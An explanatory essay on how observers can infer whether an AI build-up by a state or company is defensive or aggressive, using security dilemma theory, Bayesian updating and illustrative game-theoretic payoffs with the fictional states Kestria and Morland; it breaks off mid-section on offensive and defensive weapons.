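# How to tell whether an AI build-up is defensive or aggressive

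## What it means to call an AI build-up defensive or aggressive

An AI build-up is a sustained expansion of computing power, models, staff or military use of AI by a state or a company. States and companies usually justify a build-up by saying that a rival would otherwise develop the same capabilities first. Judging how far to believe this explanation is an old problem in international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another. Most of the methods for doing so come from work on navies, railways and missiles.

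### Two states that each blame the other

Suppose two fictional states, Kestria and Morland, both double the computing power they give to AI in the same year. Each government says it had no choice because the other was building. Both may be sincere, or one or both may be lying. Or Kestria's leaders may both fear Morland and look forward to what they could extract from it once they are ahead.

To sort these cases out, an observer has to separate capability, motive and intention. Capability is what a state could do with what it has, and the doubling lets both states train bigger models and run more copies of them. Motive is why a state wants something, such as safety or gain. Intention is what it plans to do, which can change while the motive stays the same. If Kestria wants only safety, it may plan this year to keep pace with Morland and next year to sabotage Morland's data centres, because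 its leaders no longer think keeping pace is enough. Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, draws a related distinction, treating a state's motives, its military capabilities and its information about the rival's motives as different kinds of variable.

A security seeker builds only to avoid being harmed or dominated. An aggressor would use superior power to take or impose something even if it were safe. That condition matters because frightened states can also do very aggressive things, so a state's build-up can be defensive in motive and still endanger its neighbours. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, avoids the usual label "status quo state" partly because a state with no desire to expand may still launch a war to protect itself, and its neighbours may need to deter it.

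Some actors have both motives. Glaser calls them insecure greedy states and argues that earlier theory overlooked them. He also treats greed as a matter of degree, which seems right, since few governments would refuse every gain that a large lead made possible.

Why can't the observer just look at who is building? Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares two games that help to show the difficulty. In the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well, but a hunter who runs after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. Everyone likes stag best, and each will still run if he expects somebody else to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. If "defecting" means building, Kestria ranks the outcomes like this, with 1 as the best:

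| Outcome | If Kestria wants only safety (Stag Hunt) | If Kestria would rather exploit a restrained Morland (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| Kestria builds, Morland holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both build | 3 | 3 |
| Kestria holds back, Morland builds | 4 | 4 |

The columns differ only in the top two rows. If Kestria expects Morland to build, it builds whichever column describes it. Two doublings side by side are what an observer would see between two frightened states, two greedy ones, or one of each. (How far any further fact should shift the odds takes some calculation.)

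The labels governments choose don't help much either. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reckoned that a line to Seistan would give Britain a "considerable defensive advantage" if only Britain built one, and Russia a "considerable offensive advantage" if only Russia did. The label changed with the builder, though both lines would have gone to the same place and presumably been much alike. Nicholson recommended building, but Jervis, who reprints the passage, points out that he never considered the case in which neither side built.

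### The security dilemma and two models of rivalry

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps that make one actor safer make others less safe. Groups that live alongside each other with no authority above them worry about attack. They gather power to escape the power of others, which makes the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended.

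If each side could see that the other wanted only safety, the security dilemma would be much weaker. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, give two reasons why governments can't see this. First, weapons are ambiguous, so outsiders can interpret the same deployment as defensive or as part of an attack. AI may or may not be easier to interpret. Second, no government can fully know what another is thinking. Even an accurate judgment of another government's intentions would become outdated, because leaders can't bind their successors.

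Two models of rivalry lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, states seeking security frighten each other into competition. Each sees the other as a menace, relies on threats and neglects conciliation, which confirms the other's fear. In the deterrence model, an aggressor exploits any sign of weakness. When a peaceable state offers concessions, the aggressor concludes that the state won't fight and keeps demanding more until somebody miscalculates. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, associates the spiral with the First World War and failed deterrence with the Second, but grants that neither war fits its model very well.

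Kestria should reassure Morland if the spiral model describes their rivalry, and stand firm if the deterrence model does. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, describes the choice as one between carrots and sticks, and stresses that often one works while the other makes matters worse. So Kestria's leaders can't settle the question by trying a little of whichever policy they prefer. In Jervis's view, people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what the rival wants.

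According to Glaser, the deterrence model also assumes a rival that is very greedy, feels secure, knows the other side means it no harm, and sees concessions as weakness. An insecure, greedy Morland does not fit that description, since a show of force would restrain its greed but increase its fear. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) calls deterrence the standard prescription against a greedy state and the insecure state the harder case.

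Kestria could try to combine a visible willingness to fight with promises and some attention to Morland's interests, so that the policy would not fail disastrously if its guess about Morland were wrong. Jervis recommends this but admits that neither governments nor scholars have really worked out how to do it.

Rising tension between AI rivals can look like a spiral, but it doesn't establish that the spiral model applies. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, with plenty of misperception before Pearl Harbor. Jervis does not treat this as a case for the spiral model, because Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than let Japan have it. The escalating moves mostly revealed a conflict of interest, meaning that the two countries' goals would have clashed even if neither side had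 feared the other.

### Two errors and what they cost

An observer can mistake a security seeker for an aggressor, which Booth and Wheeler call misplaced suspicion, or make the opposite error, which they call misplaced trust.

Arming against a rival that only wants security does more harm than wasting money. The rival arms in reply, both sides lose the benefits of cooperation, and the danger of a war that neither wanted rises. Richard Perle, a former American assistant secretary of defence, left out these harms when he argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. He reasoned that if the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the arms, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted some money. The rival's reply also reinforces the original suspicion. As American troops moved towards the Yalu River in the Korean War, Secretary of State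 Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility.

AI may add a risk that Perle had no reason to consider. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, note that governments that feel threatened by American AI might develop and deploy their own more recklessly to keep up.

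The standard example of misplaced trust is British policy towards Hitler. British leaders thought his grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Jervis concludes that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe". Such a policy can do harm even after it is abandoned, because a state that has won concessions by threats may, according to the MIT handout, dismiss the other side's later warnings even when they are sincere.

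Which error is worse depends on how well a state can survive being wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until a state on the Continent was clearly an aggressor. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by then. Jervis finds the same disagreement in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

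Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. His judgment is some evidence, but nobody has a reliable count of the two errors. He also says that scholars study conflicts far more than quiet relationships, and that a state's intentions may remain unclear even after every archive has opened.

### A lead that nobody could reverse

A fear similar to the one behind the hydrogen bomb programme appears in the debate about AI. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Some writers whom Patell and Guest cite claim that a country could gain one if it alone had AI systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The country might use them to design new weapons, mount devastating cyber-attacks and perhaps upset nuclear deterrence. A small early lead might also grow if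 better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

Whether any of this is possible is disputed. Patell and Guest call the capabilities speculative. They say the biggest obstacle is that the holder would have to reduce the damage it could expect from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. Coates, whose definition they adopt, concludes that sole possession of powerful AI probably wouldn't be enough.

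The belief that a decisive advantage is attainable can do harm whether or not it is true. A government that thinks its rival is on the way to such an advantage, and would use it to destroy other countries' independence, may consider attacking first. The belief also makes motives harder to judge. If a decisive advantage is attainable, a state that wrongly trusts its rival may be unable to recover, so even a state that wants only security has reason to build as fast as it can. Its haste would then look the same as a greedy state's. If no such advantage is attainable, a lagging state can safely watch for longer, and a state that knows this but still rushes looks more suspicious.

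### What "defensive" can mean for a company

Companies lead much of the work on advanced AI. A company has no territory to protect, but it can fear that a less careful rival will lead and that everyone, including the company, will have to live with the results. Here, a company builds defensively if it builds because of this fear. The concept of the security dilemma extends to companies fairly easily, since Booth and Wheeler define the dilemma as one between "states and other actors".

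The test also applies to companies. Suppose every rival became as careful as the company wants to be. A company that had been building out of fear could then slow down. One that kept building in order to impose its terms on customers, competitors or governments would be an aggressor. Many firms would presumably keep building because the product sells. That is an ordinary business motive and doesn't by itself make a firm an aggressor, but it does mean we should assume by default that a company's motives are mixed, whereas for a state mixed motives are one possibility among several.

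The problem with Kestria and Morland arises here too, because any AI company can name a less careful rival, and two companies can name each other. Jervis observes that states exaggerate how reasonable their own positions are and how hostile others are. Executives probably do the same.

Foreign governments may also give little weight to a company's motives. Patell and Guest give several reasons why they might treat American firms as part of American power. The US government may buy the firms' most strategic systems, the firms and the government may grow closer, and foreigners may believe they are already close even if they aren't. After AlphaGo, a system built by the London-based company DeepMind, became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state. So an American firm that builds AI because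 it worries about a careless competitor can unintentionally give a foreign government reason to worry about the United States.

### What outsiders can see

An AI build-up has several parts, and they differ a great deal in how visible they are.

Computing power is the easiest part of an AI build-up to observe, since it requires thousands of chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can often estimate the size of a data centre, but they can't see what runs in it, and chips training a model for drug design look the same as chips training one for breaking into networks. Anyone can test a publicly released model, but outsiders may not even know the name of one that stays inside the organisation. Job advertisements and publications provide some evidence about staff, though less of it appears when the work becomes secret. Contracts sometimes reveal military use. For example, the American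 defence department has announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, but the spending limit doesn't show what the systems will do once soldiers have them.

The visible parts are mostly evidence of capability, so an outsider may learn roughly how much Kestria has built and still know very little about what the build-up is for.

### Two routes to an answer

One way to close that gap is to assess intent directly, from internal documents, from what leaders say and do, and from intelligence. British officials often discussed asking Hitler about his intentions, and the United States did ask Stalin about his shortly after the Second World War. Direct evidence can be very good when it is genuine. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that Disraeli's government had greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, and that the most convinced Russophobe in the cabinet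 would have been reassured by the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But Jervis points out that the telegrams would be less trustworthy if the tsar knew the British were reading them, because he could have written them for British eyes.

The other way is to infer the motive from circumstances. The observer considers what an actor in Morland's position would do if it wanted only safety, and whether Morland has done something else. This means asking what threatens Morland, which of its disputes with Kestria would outlive the fear, and whether it could have chosen less menacing capabilities or accepted limits that an aggressor would refuse. This method doesn't depend on anyone's candour, and it corrects a mistake that Jervis describes. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives, but they may have misread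 its situation.

Germany before 1914 shows how a state's circumstances can explain an alarming war plan. Germany lay between France and Russia, was on bad terms with both and could not hold off both at once. Jervis argues that even a Germany content with the status quo would almost have had to adopt something like the Schlieffen Plan, under which its army would strike one enemy quickly before dealing with the other. The plan was therefore weak evidence of greed, though it was not evidence of innocence either. Officials in the British Foreign Office disagreed at the time about Germany's aims, and some seventy years after the war began, Jervis still could not say whether the answer that guided British policy had been correct.

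## How much a build-up reveals about its maker's motives

Morland has doubled the computing power it gives to AI, and Kestria's analysts want to know how much more suspicious they should be. That depends on how likely they already thought Morland was to be an aggressor, and on how much more likely an aggressor would be than a security seeker to make such a build-up.

### Updating on a build-up

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence comes in, is easiest to apply to odds. If the analysts begin with a 30% chance that Morland is an aggressor, their odds are 3 to 7. They multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the build-up is if Morland is an aggressor than if it is a security seeker:

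odds after = odds before × (chance that an aggressor builds ÷ chance that a security seeker builds)

Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that Morland is an aggressor, and that an aggressor would build with probability 0.9. If fear of Kestria would make a security seeker build with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and seeing Morland build raises the analysts' estimate only to 33%. If a security seeker would build with probability 0.3, the ratio is 3 and the estimate rises to 56%.

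Morland has done exactly the same thing in both cases. The difference lies in how a peaceful Morland would have behaved, and where fear would make nearly everyone build, building is weak evidence. Restraint can be much better evidence. Had Morland not built, the first set of numbers would have taken the analysts from 30% down to 18%, and the second set down to 6%. (This is why a costly signal, an act that an actor with other motives would find too expensive, often consists of giving something up.)

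A build-up reveals less about its maker's motives if states that only want security often build too. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, an observer can learn almost nothing about a great power's motives from its build-up. But in the mathematical model of an arms race in Kydd's (1997) *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, some states are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm. These are weak states and states that would suffer greatly from a race or a war, so a build-up by one of them should reveal more about its motives.

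In practice, the 0.8 or the 0.3 depends on Kestria's guess about how frightened Morland is, and governments can guess very badly. At a Senate hearing in 1949 on the treaty that created NATO, Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a failure of empathy, and Acheson later misjudged China's fears in Korea. If Kestria's analysts reasoned like Acheson, they might put the chance that a peaceful Morland builds at 0.1, and the same doubling would raise the estimated chance that Morland is aggressive from 30% to 79%.

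Guesses about a rival's motives can change. By the 1970s, 36% of American military officers in a survey that Jervis cites considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

Analysts can also reach too high a figure by counting one decision several times. Suppose Morland announces ten data centres over a year, all resulting from a single decision to build. If the analysts apply the ratio of 1.125 to each announcement as though it were new evidence, they reach 58%. They should apply it only once, which gives 33%.

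### How much confidence restraint needs

Kestria also has to decide whether to race. Suppose it wants only security and values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Morland holds back | Morland races |
|---|---|---|
| Kestria holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Kestria races | 3 | 2 |

This is the Stag Hunt with numbers in place of ranks. Let p be Kestria's confidence that Morland will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only if p is above two thirds, or about 67%.

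Kestria needs this much confidence, even though everyone likes mutual restraint best, because it loses more by trusting Morland wrongly than by suspecting it wrongly. If it trusts Morland wrongly, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2, and if it suspects Morland wrongly, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. The required confidence is the loss from misplaced trust divided by the sum of the two losses, here 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two-thirds.

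Now suppose that being left behind is worth −6, perhaps because Morland could then dictate terms. Kestria loses 8 if it trusts Morland wrongly and still loses 1 if it suspects Morland wrongly, so it needs 89% confidence to trust Morland, even though nobody's motives have changed.

Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to chase a rabbit rather than help his companions catch a stag, even if he prefers venison and trusts them. A state can try to make its rival less vulnerable, so that the rival needs less confidence in others to hold back. For this reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack.

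Kestria can believe that Morland's motives are probably harmless and still doubt that it will hold back. Kestria's analysts initially thought there was a 70% chance that Morland wanted only security. If a security seeker holds back with probability 0.2 and an aggressor with probability 0.1, the overall chance that Morland holds back is 17%. Raising the security seeker's probability to 0.7 increases the overall chance to only 52%. Both figures are below the 67% threshold, so Kestria should race even though it thinks Morland is probably harmless. If Morland's analysts do the same calculation about Kestria, they will reach the same conclusion.

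### One turn of a spiral

Suppose instead that Kestria and Morland both want only security, each is 75% confident that the other will hold back, and both do. Then Morland opens a large data centre, and Kestria can't tell what it is for.

Kestria's analysts judge that Morland would be twice as likely to open such a data centre if it intended to race as if it intended to hold back. Their odds in favour of restraint therefore fall from 3 to 1 to 3 to 2, or 60%. Kestria needs 67% confidence to hold back, so it races. Morland knows that its data centre was harmless and can find no reason for Kestria to race. But once Kestria is racing, Morland gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. Kestria's analysts may then take this as proof that they spotted the danger early, although Morland is racing only because Kestria did.

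A pair that started at 90% would have fallen to 82% after this scare and 69% after a second, and only a third scare would have set off the race. If being left behind had a payoff of −6, a pair at 75% would have raced from the start.

Writers on the spiral model often explain this kind of escalation by psychological bias, but Kydd shows that it can happen without bias. In his model, each state is either greedy or security-seeking. Each gathers imperfect intelligence about the other, but knows neither the other's motive nor how frightened it is. In one of the patterns he works out, greedy states and frightened security seekers build, while security seekers that trust their rival do not. A build-up therefore rules out a trusting security seeker and makes it more likely that the state is greedy. Kestria is right to become more suspicious when Morland builds, even if Morland is a frightened security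 seeker.

The process can also run the other way. A trusting security seeker reveals itself by not building, and its rival has reason to relax.

Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, adds that a spiral can start even if Kestria isn't sure that Morland feels safe. If Kestria thinks Morland may feel safe, it can't attribute the whole build-up to fear. Acheson's certainty is an extreme case, but a careful analyst would also discount fear as an explanation to some degree.

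### Building more than security requires

The fact that Morland built is poor evidence of its motives, so an observer has to look at how much it built. Under Glaser's test, the observer checks whether a build-up exceeds what its maker needs for security. Suppose Morland needs 100,000 advanced chips to keep Kestria from gaining a dangerous lead. A security seeker and an aggressor would both buy those. If Morland buys another 400,000, and a security seeker would do so with probability 0.2 and an aggressor with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 4.5. An observer who had put the probability that Morland is an aggressor at 30% would then raise it to 66%.

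Working out what Morland needs is the hard part. Writing about China and the United States in GW Research (2011), a George Washington University magazine, Glaser calls it a "grave mistake" to look only at how powerful each side is. A state is harder to attack if an ocean separates it from its rival, or if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Such a state can be safe against a much richer rival, so it has less excuse for a very large build-up.

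A state that seeks only security may also have good reasons to buy forces that can attack. Glaser lists four: attacking may be much easier than defending, the state may have promised to protect allies, it may need to win back territory lost early in a war, and the threat of a counter-attack may deter an enemy. An observer who forgets the state's allies will underestimate the forces it needs and mistake the rest for a sign of greed.

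Governments also disagree sincerely about how much security is enough, as Jervis shows with British examples. When Winston Churchill ran the navy, he counted the warships of small states as a danger because an alliance or a threat might turn them against Britain. Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India, and that the approaches kept moving further from India. Britain's neighbours could reasonably have found these requirements excessive, even if the fear behind them was real. Glaser's test directly identifies states that either demand too much security or want gain, and the observer then has to decide which.

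The test is even harder if AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, in *The Manhattan Trap*. They quote one advocate, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects those who have it to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, Morland can't stop at 100,000 chips, or at any other number that Kestria might exceed.

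In the example, a security seeker that believed this might buy the extra 400,000 chips with probability 0.8. That would lower the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 1.125 and bring the analysts' estimate back down to 33%.

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage would require a very quick jump in military capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could develop their own systems and stay roughly level. It would then make sense again to ask how much capability is enough, and Glaser's test would be meaningful again. To apply it, an observer therefore needs to judge how AI will develop and how the builder thinks it will develop.

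### What the builder believes about AI

With most weapons, an observer who knew Morland's motives and how much it feared Kestria could predict fairly well whether it would build them. Advanced AI adds a third unknown, because the builder may also fear the system it is building. If Morland's leaders think they could lose control of a very capable system, they have a reason to go slowly even if they want to conquer Kestria, since they couldn't use a system they didn't control to do it. So a state that races may doubt that it could lose control.

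Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is dangerous even if the racers' own assumptions are correct. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the project was finished. In a war game they cite, states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. A system strong enough to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to build one would leave little time to learn to control it. Even a system that stayed under control could let a handful of people overthrow their own government.

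For these reasons, they say, a state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, so the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. Their example has payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (The payoff table fits their text only if the column player's number comes first.) With these numbers, Kestria needs to be only 11% confident that Morland will hold back. It loses eight times as much by wrongly suspecting Morland as by wrongly trusting it. That ratio was reversed in the case where being left behind was worth −6 and Kestria needed 89% confidence.

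An observer can't conclude much from the structure of the game alone. Katzke and Futerman use illustrative numbers rather than estimates. They also assume for the sake of argument that states put survival first, so their result can't help an observer find out whether Morland does.

Another example is less reassuring. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of superintelligence if it built it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build, accepting a 10% risk to the human race. It would hold back if the percentages were reversed. An observer who saw it racing could infer that it feared China building superintelligence more than it feared losing control of its own, but could not infer whether it was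 greedy.

A government might instead think that losing control would be worse than losing the race. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. If both governments thought that racing each other was the worst outcome, but each still hoped to race alone, they would be playing what Jervis calls Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it won't give way. A government that loudly announced an unstoppable AI programme could then be bluffing.

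Kestria's analysts can include beliefs in their calculation. Suppose they still think Morland 30% likely to be an aggressor, and think it equally likely, whatever its motive, that its leaders take loss of control seriously or dismiss it. The probabilities of building are again invented:

| Kind of state | Before the build-up | Chance that it builds | After the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressor, dismisses loss of control | 15% | 0.9 | 22% |
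| Aggressor, fears loss of control | 15% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Security seeker, dismisses loss of control | 35% | 0.8 | 46% |
| Security seeker, fears loss of control | 35% | 0.3 | 17% |

The chance that Morland is an aggressor rises from 30% to 37%, while the chance that its leaders dismiss loss of control rises from 50% to 68%. On these numbers, the analysts have learned more about what Morland's leaders think of AI than about their intentions toward Kestria.

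Restraint is also hard to interpret without knowing what a state's leaders believe. If Morland's leaders have not grasped what superintelligence could do, they may hold back for that reason rather than out of goodwill. Their restraint could end as soon as their beliefs change.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the fear of losing control would have to be. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe, while racing gives the winner's system a 15% chance of escaping control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the system escapes, both states lose C, measured relative to the value of a safe win.

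Suppose two states are evenly matched, W is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This equals the 0.5 it would get by pausing when C is about 1.6. If C is lower than that, both states race. If C is above about 8.9, each does better to pause even if the other races. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to.

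Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable favours pausing. With the uncertainty measure at 0.2, the range in which trust determines the outcome runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. A smaller prize also favours pausing. If W is 0.7 and uncertainty stays at 0.1, the range runs from about 0.8 to 5.9.

These thresholds show why it is hard to infer a state's motive from the fact that it races. A state with a W of 1 and a C of 1.2 will race, and so will a state with a W of 0.7 and a C of 0.5. The first cares more about the winner's advantage and the second sees less danger, but they look alike from outside. W is also not a measure of greed, because the gap between winning and losing can be wide either because a state longs to dominate its rival or because it dreads being dominated.

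A state's decision to race also depends on its position. Suppose Kestria is far enough ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. Kestria does best to pause whatever Morland does, but Morland does best to race, because racing while Kestria pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Both states have the same values and the same view of the danger, but an observer might think Morland is greedier. A state that races from far behind should therefore arouse less suspicion than one that races with a comfortable lead.

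The model treats C as a fact that both states share, and leaves differences of belief to future work. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This is decent evidence of what researchers and the American public believe, but weaker evidence of what the few officials who approve a national AI programme believe, and a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. It is similarly hard to tell what a company believes when it warns about loss of control and builds quickly anyway.

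### If everyone wants only security

In a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?", the political scientist Randall Schweller argues that if all states want only security, there is no security dilemma because none of them has anything to fear. He sees no dilemma when one state is greedy either, because the others are then arming against a real threat.

Glaser answers that states can compete without an actual aggressor among them, as long as they are unsure whether they face one. Under the payoffs given earlier, a little doubt can be enough. Suppose every security seeker would hold back and every aggressor would race. If being left behind is worth 0 to Kestria, it races once it thinks Morland is more than 33% likely to be an aggressor. If being left behind is worth −6, that threshold falls to 11%.

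Even a small doubt about a rival's motives can lead to an arms race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström study a game in which each player knows only its own type. Almost every type would most prefer that nobody buy new weapons, but a few types always want to buy. Baliga and Sjöström find conditions under which an arms race is certain.

Suppose, for example, that 12% of possible rivals always race, 25% need 89% confidence that their rival will hold back before they do so themselves, and the remaining 63% need 67%. A state in the 25% group can be at most 88% confident, so it races. Now 37% race, and the remaining states can be only 63% confident, less than the 67% they need, so they race too. Two states from the largest group could therefore both build up even though neither wishes to harm the other.

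According to Glaser, even if Kestria were certain that Morland was a security seeker, that might not be enough, since frightened states can attack too. Kestria would also have to know that Morland wasn't afraid of it.

The security dilemma can persist even when one side really is an aggressor. Glaser argues that restraint towards an insecure aggressor may calm its fear enough to outweigh the military strength the other side gives up.

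Glaser also describes how a security seeker that faces a greedy rival may begin to see expansion as useful, since more territory or power would make it safer. It then ranks the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and would exploit a restrained rival if it could. Some of his colleagues in game theory object that a player's payoffs shouldn't depend on its opponent, and he concedes that a better treatment would need a game with several periods. However the effect is modelled, Morland can come to behave like a greedy state because it believes that Kestria is one, which makes its motives harder to infer from its behaviour.

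Schweller still has a point that the source of the analysts' 30% matters. If it reflects how often states in Morland's position turn out to be aggressors, then some of the resulting arms races are prudent responses to a real danger. Uncertainty is also a better explanation of why security seekers arm than of why they fight. Glaser acknowledges a puzzle that he takes from the political scientist James Fearon. War is costly, so why don't states, greedy or not, agree on a compromise instead? One reason may be that a state could gain a decisive advantage. Morland could promise not to exploit such an advantage, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the advantage.

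### Assuming the worst

John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism holds that states constantly seek more power in order to be secure. He argues that a state should assume the worst about its rivals because it can't know what they want. On this view, Kestria would have no use for likelihood ratios.

Glaser thinks this treats a lack of information as evidence of bad motives. If Morland's build-up is uninformative, Kestria's estimate should stay at 30% rather than jump to 100%. Assuming the worst can also lead a state to adopt overly competitive policies that provoke its rival. Kenneth Waltz, the most prominent theorist of realism, the school Mearsheimer belongs to, did not accept the position either. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder praises Mearsheimer's theory as a major advance but finds its pessimism not fully justified.

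Motives are also probably less hidden than Mearsheimer supposes. In Kydd's model, states learn about each other from what they build and what they choose not to build. Kydd has argued elsewhere that open debate in a mature democracy reveals something about the country's motives, because politicians who argue with one another at home can't shape the whole debate to deceive a foreign government.

Glaser points out, however, that a democracy that overestimates how harmless it looks may build without restraint and then, as Acheson did, mistake its rival's response for a sign of greed.

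Mearsheimer's advice is sometimes right, though for a different reason. Suppose Kestria is 75% confident that Morland will hold back. With the original payoffs, restraint is worth 3 on average and racing 2.75, so Kestria would lose a little by assuming the worst, and more if its own racing then drove Morland to race. If being left behind is worth −6, restraint is worth only 1.5 on average, and Kestria should race because misplaced trust would do so much harm, even though it still thinks Morland will probably hold back. If Kestria later found a way to survive being second, it could stop racing.

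## Whether defensive and offensive AI can be told apart

Kestria's analysts could learn more from Morland's build-up if a state that wanted only protection would build different things from one that wanted to attack. Whether it would depends on the weapon. Jervis made the ability to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones one of two variables that determine how severe the security dilemma is.

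### Jervis's four worlds

The other variable is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether the available technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Jervis splits it into two questions: how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that can attack, and whether a state does better by striking first or by waiting. The cost of defence mostly affects arms races. If defence costs less than attack, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller still, and the race dies down. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis, when it can push even a peaceful state to attack.

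Distinguishability is how well an observer can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive forces look alike** | Security seekers arm and behave like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | Security seekers still alarm each other, but modest forces can keep them safe |
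| **Defensive and offensive forces differ** | Security seekers can arm differently from aggressors, but an attack may well succeed | Security seekers are safe, and aggressors give themselves away by what they build |

Jervis thinks most periods of history came closest to the top right-hand box. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, because its leaders saw little difference between defensive and offensive forces and believed that attacking was much easier than defending. They were wrong about attacking, as trenches and machine guns soon showed. Jervis argues that if they had understood the technology, even Germany could have made itself secure by building strong defences on both its frontiers. So an observer of AI has to ask whether leaders believe attacking is easier than defending, as well as whether it is.

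If security seekers and aggressors would buy the same weapons, an observer can learn much only from how many they buy. If defensive and offensive weapons differ, a security seeker can buy fortifications without the forces that would threaten its neighbours. An aggressor can imitate this only by going without the means of attack for as long as it keeps up the pretence. Two security seekers can therefore recognise each other by what they buy. Each also gets some warning if the other turns aggressive, because offensive forces usually take time to build and are hard to hide.

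Governments reason this way, sometimes badly. In 1906 Britain rejected a Russian protest about British activities in part of Persia, arguing that the area mattered to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack India or put pressure on Britain. Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others.

### Few weapons are purely defensive

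Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the interwar disarmament talks, thought the distinction was hopeless. He said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister agreed and concluded that one could only ask what the country concerned intended, which doesn't help an observer trying to infer those intentions from the weapons.

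Aggressors want defences too. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could no longer enter Germany, and would rethink their foreign policies. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its advancing troops, even though such missiles can only hit aircraft that come within their range.

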